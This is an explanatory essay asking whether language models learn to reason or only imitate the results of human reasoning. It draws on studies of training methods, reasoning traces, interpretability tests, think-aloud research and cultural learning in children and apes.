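# Do Language Models Learn to Reason or Only Copy the Results of Human Reasoning?

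## What separates copying the results of reasoning from learning to reason?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. People wrote most of the training text, and much of it records the results of solving problems, such as textbook proofs, working programs and the moves of chess games. Those people's ability to solve problems came from evolution, need and years of feedback. The network is trained on the text they produced, from which it may learn a way to solve problems or only learn in detail what solutions look like.

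We cannot tell from test scores whether a model has learned to reason or only copies the results of reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of the dispute, Mondorf and Plank (2024) define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". They separate reasoning performance, which is how often a system is right, from reasoning behaviour, which is how it gets there. They concluded that models relied on surface patterns, but the models they surveyed are now several generations old. The distinction between performance and behaviour is still the right place to start.

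### One puzzle

An example problem is to make 50 from the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8, using each exactly once with ordinary arithmetic. One solution is 7×8=56, 2×3=6, 56−6=50.

The product is the finished expression, 7×8−2×3. A reader can check it in seconds and learns nothing from it about how anyone found it.

A reasoning trace is a written record of intermediate steps. The three equations above are a tidy example. A fuller trace might also include a failed attempt, such as (8+7)×3+2 = 47, followed by a return to the four original numbers and then 7×8.

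The reasoning process is how the solver came to try 8+7 first, reject 47 and choose 7×8 next, and none of that has to be written down. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to record as much of this process as possible. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, the same puzzle with the target fixed at 24, and turned nearly 5,000 recorded attempts into graphs of the positions each player visited. But the graphs left out remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here", and players may have considered things they never mentioned.

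Any reasoning a language model does takes place in its activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output, and perhaps partly in the text that the model writes and then takes in again. Whether that text also reports the reasoning is a separate question. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) objects to the term "reasoning trace" because it suggests that the text does. The term is too common to avoid, but its use should not be taken to imply this.

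### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Software cuts the text into tokens, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes as "often just a few characters long", and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text y₁, y₂, … the training program computes a loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t}),$$

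where p is the probability that the network, with weights θ, gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then shifts the weights a little to bring the loss down, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Some tokens take real work to predict. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of (x²−1)(x+1)/(x³−x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, so the next token is certain for anyone who does the algebra, yet the GPT-4o and Claude models of the time never got it right when they had to answer at once. Writing out the steps helped. The loss itself depends only on the probabilities, so two networks that compute them in quite different ways can score the same.

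Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text. Developers collect questions with the outputs they want and train the model to reproduce those outputs. In the notation of *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), each example consists of a question x, an expert trace z\* and an answer y\*, and training raises the probability of z\* followed by y\*. The expert can be a person, a conventional search program or another language model whose traces the developers filter. For the puzzle, the model would see the detour through 47, and learn to reproduce it, only if the expert had left it in the trace. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) compares next-token training to imitation learning, in which a learner copies a demonstrator's recorded behaviour, and concludes that a model's written steps imitate the form of reasoning. The comparison is fair but doesn't establish the conclusion by itself,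 because a learner that copies enough worked examples might also pick up the method behind them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a demonstrator's, a program scores them, and training strengthens the ones that score well. Suppose the model writes sixteen attempts at the puzzle and three of them end in an expression that equals 50. Training makes those three more likely, including any pointless detours in them, because the standard method, as *Native Reasoning Models* describes it, reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, roughly divides the work among three methods: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning against a learned judge teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a checking program teaches judgment. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej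 Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this last method the new major stage of training and described models as developing strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans" (inner quotation marks his).

### What counts as search

The puzzle has 36 possible first moves, because there are six pairs of numbers and each pair gives six results (subtraction and division work in both orders). There are then 18 second moves and 6 last moves, which makes 3,888 sequences, most of which don't reach 50. A process is searching these sequences if it generates steps and keeps or drops them by checking them against a goal.

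Such a process needs possible next steps to choose from and a way to evaluate unfinished positions. For example, 56 with 2 and 3 left over is promising because 56 is 6 away from 50, and 2 × 3 is 6. The process also needs an exact test for whether it has reached the goal. The attempt that came to 47 failed only because the target was 50. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) writes the test for the Game of 24 as a target state, a complete expression that has the right value and uses each number once. Finally, the process needs backtracking, which means returning to an earlier position when a series of steps fails.

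It is not always obvious whether a language model or the program around it is doing the searching. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a language model proposes equations for the Game of 24 and rates each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", while an ordinary program keeps the best five positions at every step. Keeping five serves much of the purpose of backtracking, because the search can drop a bad position and continue from the others. Since the program selects which positions to keep, a good score reflects the program and the model together and doesn't show what the model can do alone.

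A model on its own could search either in its activations or in the text it generates. In internal search, the network would compare several first steps and settle on 7×8 within the computation of a single output, before writing anything. In written-out search, the attempts and the backtracking appear in the generated text. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats written-out search as a series of attempts in which each one depends on the failures before it, and contrasts this with sampling the same attempts independently. Xiang and colleagues call written-out search "internalized" because no outside program runs it, even though the attempts still appear in the text.

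A model can also produce the words that accompany a search without searching. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported an "aha moment" in the traces of an intermediate version of R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" marks an inner change, whereas the model's next step differs only in having one more token to work from. This argument slightly overreaches, since the activations that produced the "aha" could have registered an error. Still, "let me go back" is evidence of backtracking only if the model then continues from an earlier position.

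### Four tests and their limits

A model can solve familiar problems by remembering answers or by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training examples without the computation they were meant to require. Researchers have four main ways to check whether correct answers come from reasoning instead. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to iGSM, which generates school-style word problems and records every dependency between quantities. They trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Their main model learned only from correct traces with no unnecessary steps.

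One test is to change only the goal. A system is retargetable if it can find the means to the new goal, which a table of stored answers cannot do if that goal was absent from training. For example, a model that searches should be able to make 62 from 2, 3, 7 and 8, using 7×8+2×3. But a model that habitually multiplies numbers in pairs should also manage this, because only one sign differs from the earlier solution. A target of 24 is a more informative test because it takes a different route, (8−2)×(7−3).

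In the iGSM training problems, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain of dependencies. Puduppully and colleagues changed the question to be about other quantities, and the model still solved 87% of the 20-operation problems. But 3.7% of those correct answers included unnecessary steps, compared with 0.4% for the original questions, and at least 89% of the unnecessary quantities led toward the quantity in the original question. So the model mostly adapted to the new questions, with a small leftover effect that scoring only the answers would have missed.

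A second test uses problems harder than any in training. The same model scored 98.8% at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23, where a program that always answered zero would get about 15%. A rule that works only at the training sizes could not produce these scores, so success here is decent evidence that the model learned a procedure that extends to longer problems. Failure is harder to interpret, because small errors add up over a long solution even when the procedure is sound. That accumulation does not explain the drop here, because the error rate per operation also rose. Had it stayed where it was at 15 operations, accuracy at 23 would have been about 98%.

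This test also requires knowing what the training data contained. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, criticizes leading open work on reinforcement learning for building on models whose developers do not reveal their pretraining data.

Checking each written step catches right answers that rest on wrong derivations. The iGSM checker verifies that every step uses exactly the quantities it should and gets the arithmetic right. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23, and about half of those invalid traces had errors that could be found only by comparing them with the problem. Some checks also test whether a step contributes to the conclusion, a property that Mondorf and Plank list as utility. This criterion must be applied carefully to search, because a search includes correct steps that don't lead to the answer. When the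 target is 50, for example, 8+7=15 is correct arithmetic, but no continuation from it reaches the target.

The check cannot show what happens inside the network. Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning there. In one experiment, they scrambled the opening tenth of the sentences in every training trace. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it scored 60.1% at 23 operations, as good as the model trained on clean traces. A model trained to answer with no trace at all scored 17.7%. The scrambled text was helping, but reading it step by step would not reveal how. Nor does a valid trace show that the model used those steps to reach its answer, since it could compute the answer first and write a proper derivation afterwards.

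The remaining test examines the network's internal activations. Researchers often begin with a probe, a small model that they train to read information from the activations. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), probes show what information is present but not whether the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does with a causal intervention. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. With the puzzle, they could run the network once with the target 50 and once with 62, then copy the activations that supposedly hold the target from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the minus sign in the first answer turns into a plus.

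A single success of this kind proves little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for four results together: patching restores a behaviour, removing the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A good match between a network and a proposed algorithm is also weaker evidence the more freedom researchers had in matching them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they got a perfect match from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps beforehand, usually to linear ones, and the result is only as reliable as the assumption that networks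 store information in that form.

### A weaker and a stronger question

"Does it reason?" can mean two things. The weaker question is whether a language model has any search process of its own, one that generates candidates, judges them against a goal, and still works when the goal changes. The stronger question is whether it has the process that people use. A chess engine searches by examining millions of positions a second, which is nothing like how a grandmaster searches. Kambhampati and colleagues set "human-like reasoning" aside because it is hard to define, and ask only whether the written steps lead logically to the solution.

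The stronger question can be tested on a narrow task. Wurgaft and colleagues found that players of the Game of 24 returned to the same short sequences of operations far more often than a program making random moves did. Players set a subgoal, such as reaching two factors of 24, in only 9% of attempts, but they solved 65% of the attempts with exactly one subgoal, compared with 53% of those with none. Of the players who failed a puzzle that required division, 47% had never tried dividing. A model could solve all of these puzzles without sharing any of those habits. It could also produce a player's "Can I make 12?" in the right place without using 12 as a subgoal. To answer the stronger question, researchers would have to compare a model's successes and blind spots with records of people at work, and then intervene on the network to test whether any similarity extends beyond the text to the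 model's internal computation.

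## How much of the reasoning behind a text does the text record?

Most authors write after they have solved the problem, for readers who want the solution and don't need the failed attempts. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), a talk for the BBC, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that research papers misrepresent the thinking behind them. He said scientists write the results section as if they had gathered the facts without any expectations, and wait until the discussion section to consider what the facts mean. According to Medawar, scientists actually begin with a guess, which determines which experiments they run and which observations they consider relevant. He admitted to exaggerating and offered his account as a hypothesis for later speakers to test.

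The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had already drawn Medawar's distinction in 1938, separating the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how they defend it to others. Medawar made an exception for deduction, where deriving a theorem also proves it. The finished derivation does prove the theorem, but someone still had to choose its steps, just as someone had to choose 7×8 in the four-number puzzle. The mathematician George Pólya made a similar point about whole proofs in *How to Solve It* (1945), writing that finished mathematics looks deductive but is developed through guesses and experiments.

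Some of the reasoning behind a text may never have been in words. In the 1940s, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues how they worked. Most said they thought in vague images, and Hadamard reported that he himself found words only afterwards. A more candid author could include the failed attempts in the text, but could not record the images themselves.

### Texts that keep some of the process

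Some kinds of text keep more than a research paper does. In a forum thread, someone stuck on the puzzle might write "I keep getting 47", and a reply might suggest starting from 56. The version history of a program preserves the faulty code next to the repair, though usually not the thinking that led from one to the other. Worked solutions give intermediate steps, but mostly the correct ones. Lecture transcripts catch a teacher's slips and corrections, although the teacher normally knows the answer in advance. (A conventional solver program can write out every dead end, but that is a record of the program's search.)

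Think-aloud protocols, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, record the most reasoning. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes a typical session. Ten students talked through chemistry problems, a researcher prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than five seconds, and software transcribed the speech with a start and end time for each utterance. Think-aloud records are scarce. Wurgaft and colleagues say the method fell out of favour largely because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much labour.

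The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people who say aloud the thoughts they are already attending to may slow down but don't change the course of their thinking. They did not extend this claim to asking people for explanations, which can change how they think.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

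These findings are compatible, because a solver can report the thought "seven times eight" as it comes to mind without knowing why it did. So even a full think-aloud transcript is a better record of the ideas a person considered than of what produced them. When an author explains afterwards how an idea arose, the explanation may be a plausible guess, and a model trained on the text would learn that guess too.

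### Human and model traces side by side

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared think-aloud transcripts with the traces that models write. They gathered 192,709 traces from 18 models and 54 recordings from 18 people. Their coding scheme has 28 elements, including backtracking, verification, abstraction (generalizing from specific cases) and self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do). GPT-4.1 coded the full set of model traces, but the direct comparison used 30 traces that people had coded by hand. Self-awareness appeared in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the model traces, and abstraction in 54% and 36%. Models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did.

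The gap in abstraction could well be due to chance, since there are at most 30 traces on each side. The gap in self-awareness is less likely to be, but the people were speaking and could search the web and take notes, which may have given them more opportunities to mention what they didn't know. Kargupta and colleagues call the human recordings a qualitative reference, not a benchmark.

One of their problems asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. A participant solved it in 166 tokens by noting that the missing corners have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the numbers of black and white squares no longer match. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens and went back over the colours of the corners. It correctly concluded that the dominoes cannot cover the board, but also wrongly stated that the black and white counts balance.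 On a question about health policy, however, the person used more tokens than the model, 2,071 against 747.

Two other studies apply schemes from research on human thinking but include no human traces. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, took most of their categories from Alan Schoenfeld, who developed them by studying videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. They used GPT-5 to sort 410,991 sentences, from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems, into eight categories: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying, monitoring and answering. GPT-5 agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 7,067 sentences. Qwen-3-32B used 11.6% of its tokens for exploring and 10.5% for verifying with its reasoning mode on, compared with 1.0% and 3.4% with it off. Exploring also made up about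 1% of tokens for OpenAI's o3-mini, but its trace is hidden, so Li and colleagues could code only its final response.

Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, compared seven models' reasoning traces with their written solutions to 3,138 mathematics problems. They labelled each step with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking from education. Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but 5.4% in the solutions, while applying a procedure rose from 33.9% to 44.9%. The solutions leave out much of the checking, as the research papers Medawar described leave out guessing, but here researchers can measure the difference because they have both versions. The traces may also be incomplete records of the models' reasoning.

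Many open models learned these habits from other models' traces rather than from human writing. Six of the sixteen text models that Kargupta and colleagues studied are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public fine-tuning set with 350,000 examples from R1. Li and colleagues found that models trained on R1's traces divide their tokens in roughly the same proportions as R1. The smallest spends 13.2% of its tokens exploring and 11.4% verifying, compared with 9.2% and 10.2% for R1. Agreement among these models is weak evidence about what models learn from human text, because they all learned from R1.

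### Which documents a model draws on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went to the pretraining data itself. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For each response a model gave, they estimated the influence of every document x:

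$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Here f measures how well the model, with weights θ, predicts the response. L is the loss on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result approximates how much f would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model without each document would measure each one's effect exactly, but doing that five million times would take too much computation.

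The researchers asked each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with answers to individual steps, but those documents ranked below the top 500.

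Instead, documents that showed the method ranked highly. One task was to find the slope of the line through two points. Code or mathematics for computing a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected from its share of the data.

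The five million documents are a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the repeated appearance of relevant methods supports them. A bigger limitation here is that finding a slope takes no search, since anyone who knows the formula subtracts twice and divides. The study is good evidence that models learn procedures from text that states or demonstrates them, but it doesn't show whether they learn to find a solution when no document gives a formula, as with the four-number puzzle.

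### Writing the missing thoughts back in

A model may be able to guess the reasoning that authors leave out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They split mathematical web pages into passages and asked GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. They then trained a small model, with 1.1 billion weights, on the passages and these generated thoughts together. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on repeats of the same pages without the thoughts gave 5.7%, and training on a much larger supply of fresh pages gave 11.2%.

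GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than the small model it was helping to train, so part of this gain comes from learning from a stronger model. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages with detailed reasoning steps mixed into the text, and the small model reached 19.4%. More than half of the improvement over fresh pages therefore came from having the stronger model's reasoning in some form. Pairing each thought with the passage it explained added another six points.

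Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, placing one long thought after each document, so the thought reads like a student's commentary on a finished text. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, inserted thoughts within the text. All three groups tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Study | Model trained | Writer of the thoughts | Score after ordinary text | Score after text with thoughts |
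|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | TinyLlama, 1.1B | GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | New 8B model | 7B model taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | gpt-oss-120b | 15.6% | 40.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-120b | 82.2% | 63.9% |

Wang and colleagues' result is the cleanest because they trained both models from scratch on the same number of tokens. The model trained with thoughts did far better, even though its training data included only about a third as many documents.

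Before any of this extra training, Tan and colleagues' Llama scored 1.2%. But Wang and colleagues report 47.0% for the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B when the prompt included five worked examples. Much of the rise to 40.8% may therefore come from teaching the model to write out its steps without examples, which it could already do when given some to follow.

Qwen3-8B started at 90.7%. Both kinds of extra text lowered its score, and the version with thoughts lowered it much more. A short round of reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 89.1%. Inserted thoughts evidently help most when a model has seen little written-out reasoning before.

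Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could supply its own thoughts after a first round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage X, the model wrote four candidate thoughts Z. The program then drew one of them at random, with chances proportional to the weight

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

The numerator is large when the thought is plausible on its own and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model would generate the thought when given the passage, so dividing by it offsets the model's tendency to generate some thoughts more often than others. The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the cycle. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, so the gains don't depend on a stronger teacher model at every step.

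But this weight favours thoughts that make the finished text easier to predict, and the author's real thoughts may not. Suppose a page gives the solution 7×8−2×3. The thought "56 is 6 too many, and 2×3 is 6" makes that line much easier to predict. The attempt that ended in 47 hardly helps, even if the author tried it first. The procedure would therefore tend to fill the gap with a tidy derivation and omit the failed attempt, as the page did.

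## What do people copy from their culture, and what do they bring to it?

People also learn from finished results that don't show the failed attempts behind them. A child who learns long division, or how to string a bow, receives a method that took generations to work out, usually with little explanation of why it works. People still learn to reason, so learning from other people's results doesn't rule it out. But children bring abilities of their own to what they copy, while a network starts training with random weights. How far the comparison holds depends on which of the children's abilities make learning to reason possible.

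### An evolved talent for learning from others

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. One explanation is that a bigger brain makes people better at all mental tasks, from remembering to planning. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a narrower explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is that people evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them. These skills would appear early in childhood, and most of the other cognitive differences between adult humans and apes would come from what children then learn from their culture. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

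If people are simply more intelligent than apes, children too young for school should do better than apes on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should do better only on social tasks. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six were about other individuals. The table shows the share of correct responses for each group of tasks and for some of the tasks separately.

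| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The pattern fits the cultural hypothesis, but much of it comes from one task. The social score averages three scales, and the scale for copying a demonstrated solution accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Each participant had only three trials on that scale. The demonstrator was also human, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether apes dealt with a human or another ape.

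They also concede that the children beat the apes at three of the four tasks about causes. An ability to understand hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's intentions, may therefore set people apart from apes. If so, even the human talent for copying depends on some understanding of why things happen.

Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the study, describes the underlying skills as shared intentionality. People can and want to form joint goals, attend to the same thing together and teach. A child who uses these skills while watching a parent tie a knot knows the parent's goal, which a list of hand movements would not include.

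The biologists Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart extend the "cultural intelligence hypothesis" to other species. In their version, species with more chances to learn socially evolve to be more intelligent overall, because the mechanisms that improve social learning also improve learning alone. According to *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), the name first stood for the idea that social learning helped great apes other than humans evolve larger brains, and Herrmann and colleagues later applied it to people. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (2016), Forss, Willems and colleagues compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested both in zoos to keep the animals' surroundings similar. The Sumatrans solved problems better and were more cautious. This is what van Schaik and Burkart would predict, although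 two species can differ in many ways besides sociability. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (2019) describes a broader comparison of 184 primate species.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) objects that living in groups has serious disadvantages, so the exchange of information would have to bring large benefits to explain it. The only relevant evidence it finds is that female baboons' foraging skill around weaning predicts their lifetime reproductive success, and at that age they have had little time to learn from the group. The objection concerns why primates have large brains and does not affect Herrmann and colleagues' results about children. If van Schaik and Burkart are right, though, the evolution that made people good at copying also made them better at solving problems alone.

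The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes how little anyone could work out alone. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all the men eventually died, in a region where Inuit hunters raised families. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they lacked techniques that had accumulated over many generations. Henrich and his colleagues Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson conclude that no individual is clever enough to invent the techniques needed to survive in such a place. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give more credit to individual reasoning about causes and see copying as the way good ideas spread.

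Copying is useful only when there is someone worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* models populations of learners with different capacities. Social learning takes hold reliably only when the learners know a moderate amount. If they know too little, their behaviour is too unreliable for others to copy, and if they know a great deal, they hardly need one another. Text written by people is an unusually good source by this standard, because the writers had already solved many of the problems they wrote about.

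### Does culture supply the thinking as well?

Even if people evolved to learn from others, culture may not supply the thinking skills themselves. In the four-number puzzle, the numerals and the multiplication table come from culture, and a teacher can pass on the advice to work backwards from the target. The origin of the ability to compare several moves and reject the bad ones is less clear.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky believed that children acquire much of this from other people too. In his account, children first use a mental skill with other people and only later in their own heads. A parent helping with the puzzle asks "What have you got left?", and some months later the child asks the same question silently. In the early 1930s his colleague Alexander Luria gave logic problems to farmers in Central Asia. He told them that all bears in the far north are white, named a northern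 place and asked what colour the bears there were. Many farmers with no schooling refused to answer because they had never been there. Luria took this as evidence that schooling produces abstract deduction.

But someone who rejects a premise may still be able to reason from it. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave similar problems to unschooled adults in Brazil and told them the premises described another planet. The adults then reasoned much more accurately. Schooling may mainly teach people when to accept a premise for the sake of argument, which is a useful convention but a smaller thing to learn than deduction.

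In *Grist and mills*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends the cultural account to the skills that make cultural learning possible. She calls the knowledge that people acquire from one another "grist", and the mental processes they use to acquire it "mills". She argues that the mills, which she later named "cognitive gadgets", are largely cultural too, though most researchers assume that people inherit them genetically. Her model case is reading, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special capacity for it, yet literate adults read quickly and automatically because teaching has reshaped older abilities. She thinks imitation develops similarly, as adults copy babies' movements and babies learn to connect what they see with what they feel themselves doing.

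The evidence on newborns has shifted in her favour. A 1977 study by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial gestures, which would mean imitation is innate. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first weeks, with a wider range of gestures, and found no reliable imitation. Herrmann and colleagues' results can't settle whether imitation is innate, because the children they tested had already spent two and a half years in a family and about a year using language.

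Heyes accepts that culture builds on powerful general learning and an inborn interest in faces and voices. Her critics think this is too little, and some of their best evidence comes from deaf children in Nicaragua. When new schools brought these children together from the late 1970s, no adult there could teach them a sign language. They built one out of their own gestures, and younger children made its grammar more regular. The children needed other people to do this, but they had no finished language to copy.

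Chimpanzees can also learn from others what they can't invent alone, although people rely on this ability far more. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), 66 chimpanzees had three months with a puzzle box and everything needed to open it, but none succeeded. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the technique.

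If Heyes is right that ways of thinking pass from person to person, there is more reason to think that a language model could learn to reason from what people write. But the gadgets she describes form over years of interaction in which adults respond to the particular child. Written text contains the adult's side of some of these exchanges, but the adult was responding to someone other than the model.

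### Copying a result and copying actions

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of copying. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) defines imitation as copying precise body actions and emulation as copying end-products. For example, someone can imitate a basket weaver by repeating each movement, or emulate the weaver by looking at the finished basket and making a similar one by whatever method works.

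Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed the difference in 2005 with a puzzle box containing a reward. A person pushed a stick into a hole in the top of the box, which did nothing useful, and then used the stick in a lower opening to get the reward. When the box was opaque, young chimpanzees copied both actions. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top hole only hit a barrier, and they mostly skipped that step. Three- and four-year-old children copied the useless actions with both boxes.

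The chimpanzees' behaviour looks more intelligent in this experiment, but when a technique is hard to understand, a learner who drops every step without an obvious purpose will sometimes drop one that matters. Children's willingness to copy everything, which psychologists call over-imitation, preserves such steps even if nobody knows what they are for.

Children do pay attention to reasons when they can see them. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, most of the infants used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, most used their hands. The infants apparently thought the forehead mattered only if she could have used her hands instead. In another experiment, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to pull a toy apart and failed.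 The children pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone do so.

The distinction between copying results and copying actions applies only roughly to the four-number puzzle. A learner who sees 7×8−2×3 has the result, and a learner who sees the worked steps has something closer to the actions, but neither sees why the solver chose those steps. A person who reproduces a basket from the finished object has to work out how to weave it, whereas writing out 7×8−2×3 again takes no arithmetic. A model that reproduces a written product has therefore done less than a person who emulates a physical one. The model has to do something comparable only when the numbers or the target change and the old answer no longer fits.

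### Products that improve over generations

Experimenters can imitate cultural change with chains or small groups of people in which newcomers replace earlier members and learn from what they did. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, organized 700 people into 70 such groups to make paper aeroplanes. Depending on the group, newcomers could watch others fold, examine finished planes, receive teaching, or do some combination of these. Any one of the three, including only examining finished planes, was enough for the planes to improve.

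Paper aeroplanes are an easy case for emulation, because most people have made one before and the folds remain visible. In 2014 Helen Wasielewski published an experiment with a less familiar task, building a device from reed and clay that would support as much weight as possible. The finished device shows less of how it was made than a folded sheet does. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, groups who watched other people build made successive improvements, while groups who saw only the completed devices did not.

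Zwirner and Thornton criticized this comparison because Wasielewski's emulators didn't know how much weight the earlier devices had held, so they couldn't tell which ones were worth copying. In their own experiment, participants had five minutes to make a basket from 13 materials and then carried as much rice in it as they could. The experiment had ten chains of six people for each kind of social learning, and another ten people who each made six baskets alone. Emulators could inspect earlier baskets and learned how much rice each had carried.

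Emulation worked with that information, and the last basket carried more than the first in eight of the ten emulation chains, compared with eight of the imitation chains and seven of the teaching chains. All ten people working alone improved too, and the four conditions did not differ significantly. Emulators changed materials from one basket to the next more often than people in the other conditions. Participants who knew how the previous basket had performed made more changes after a poor result, so knowing the score evidently helped them decide what to keep.

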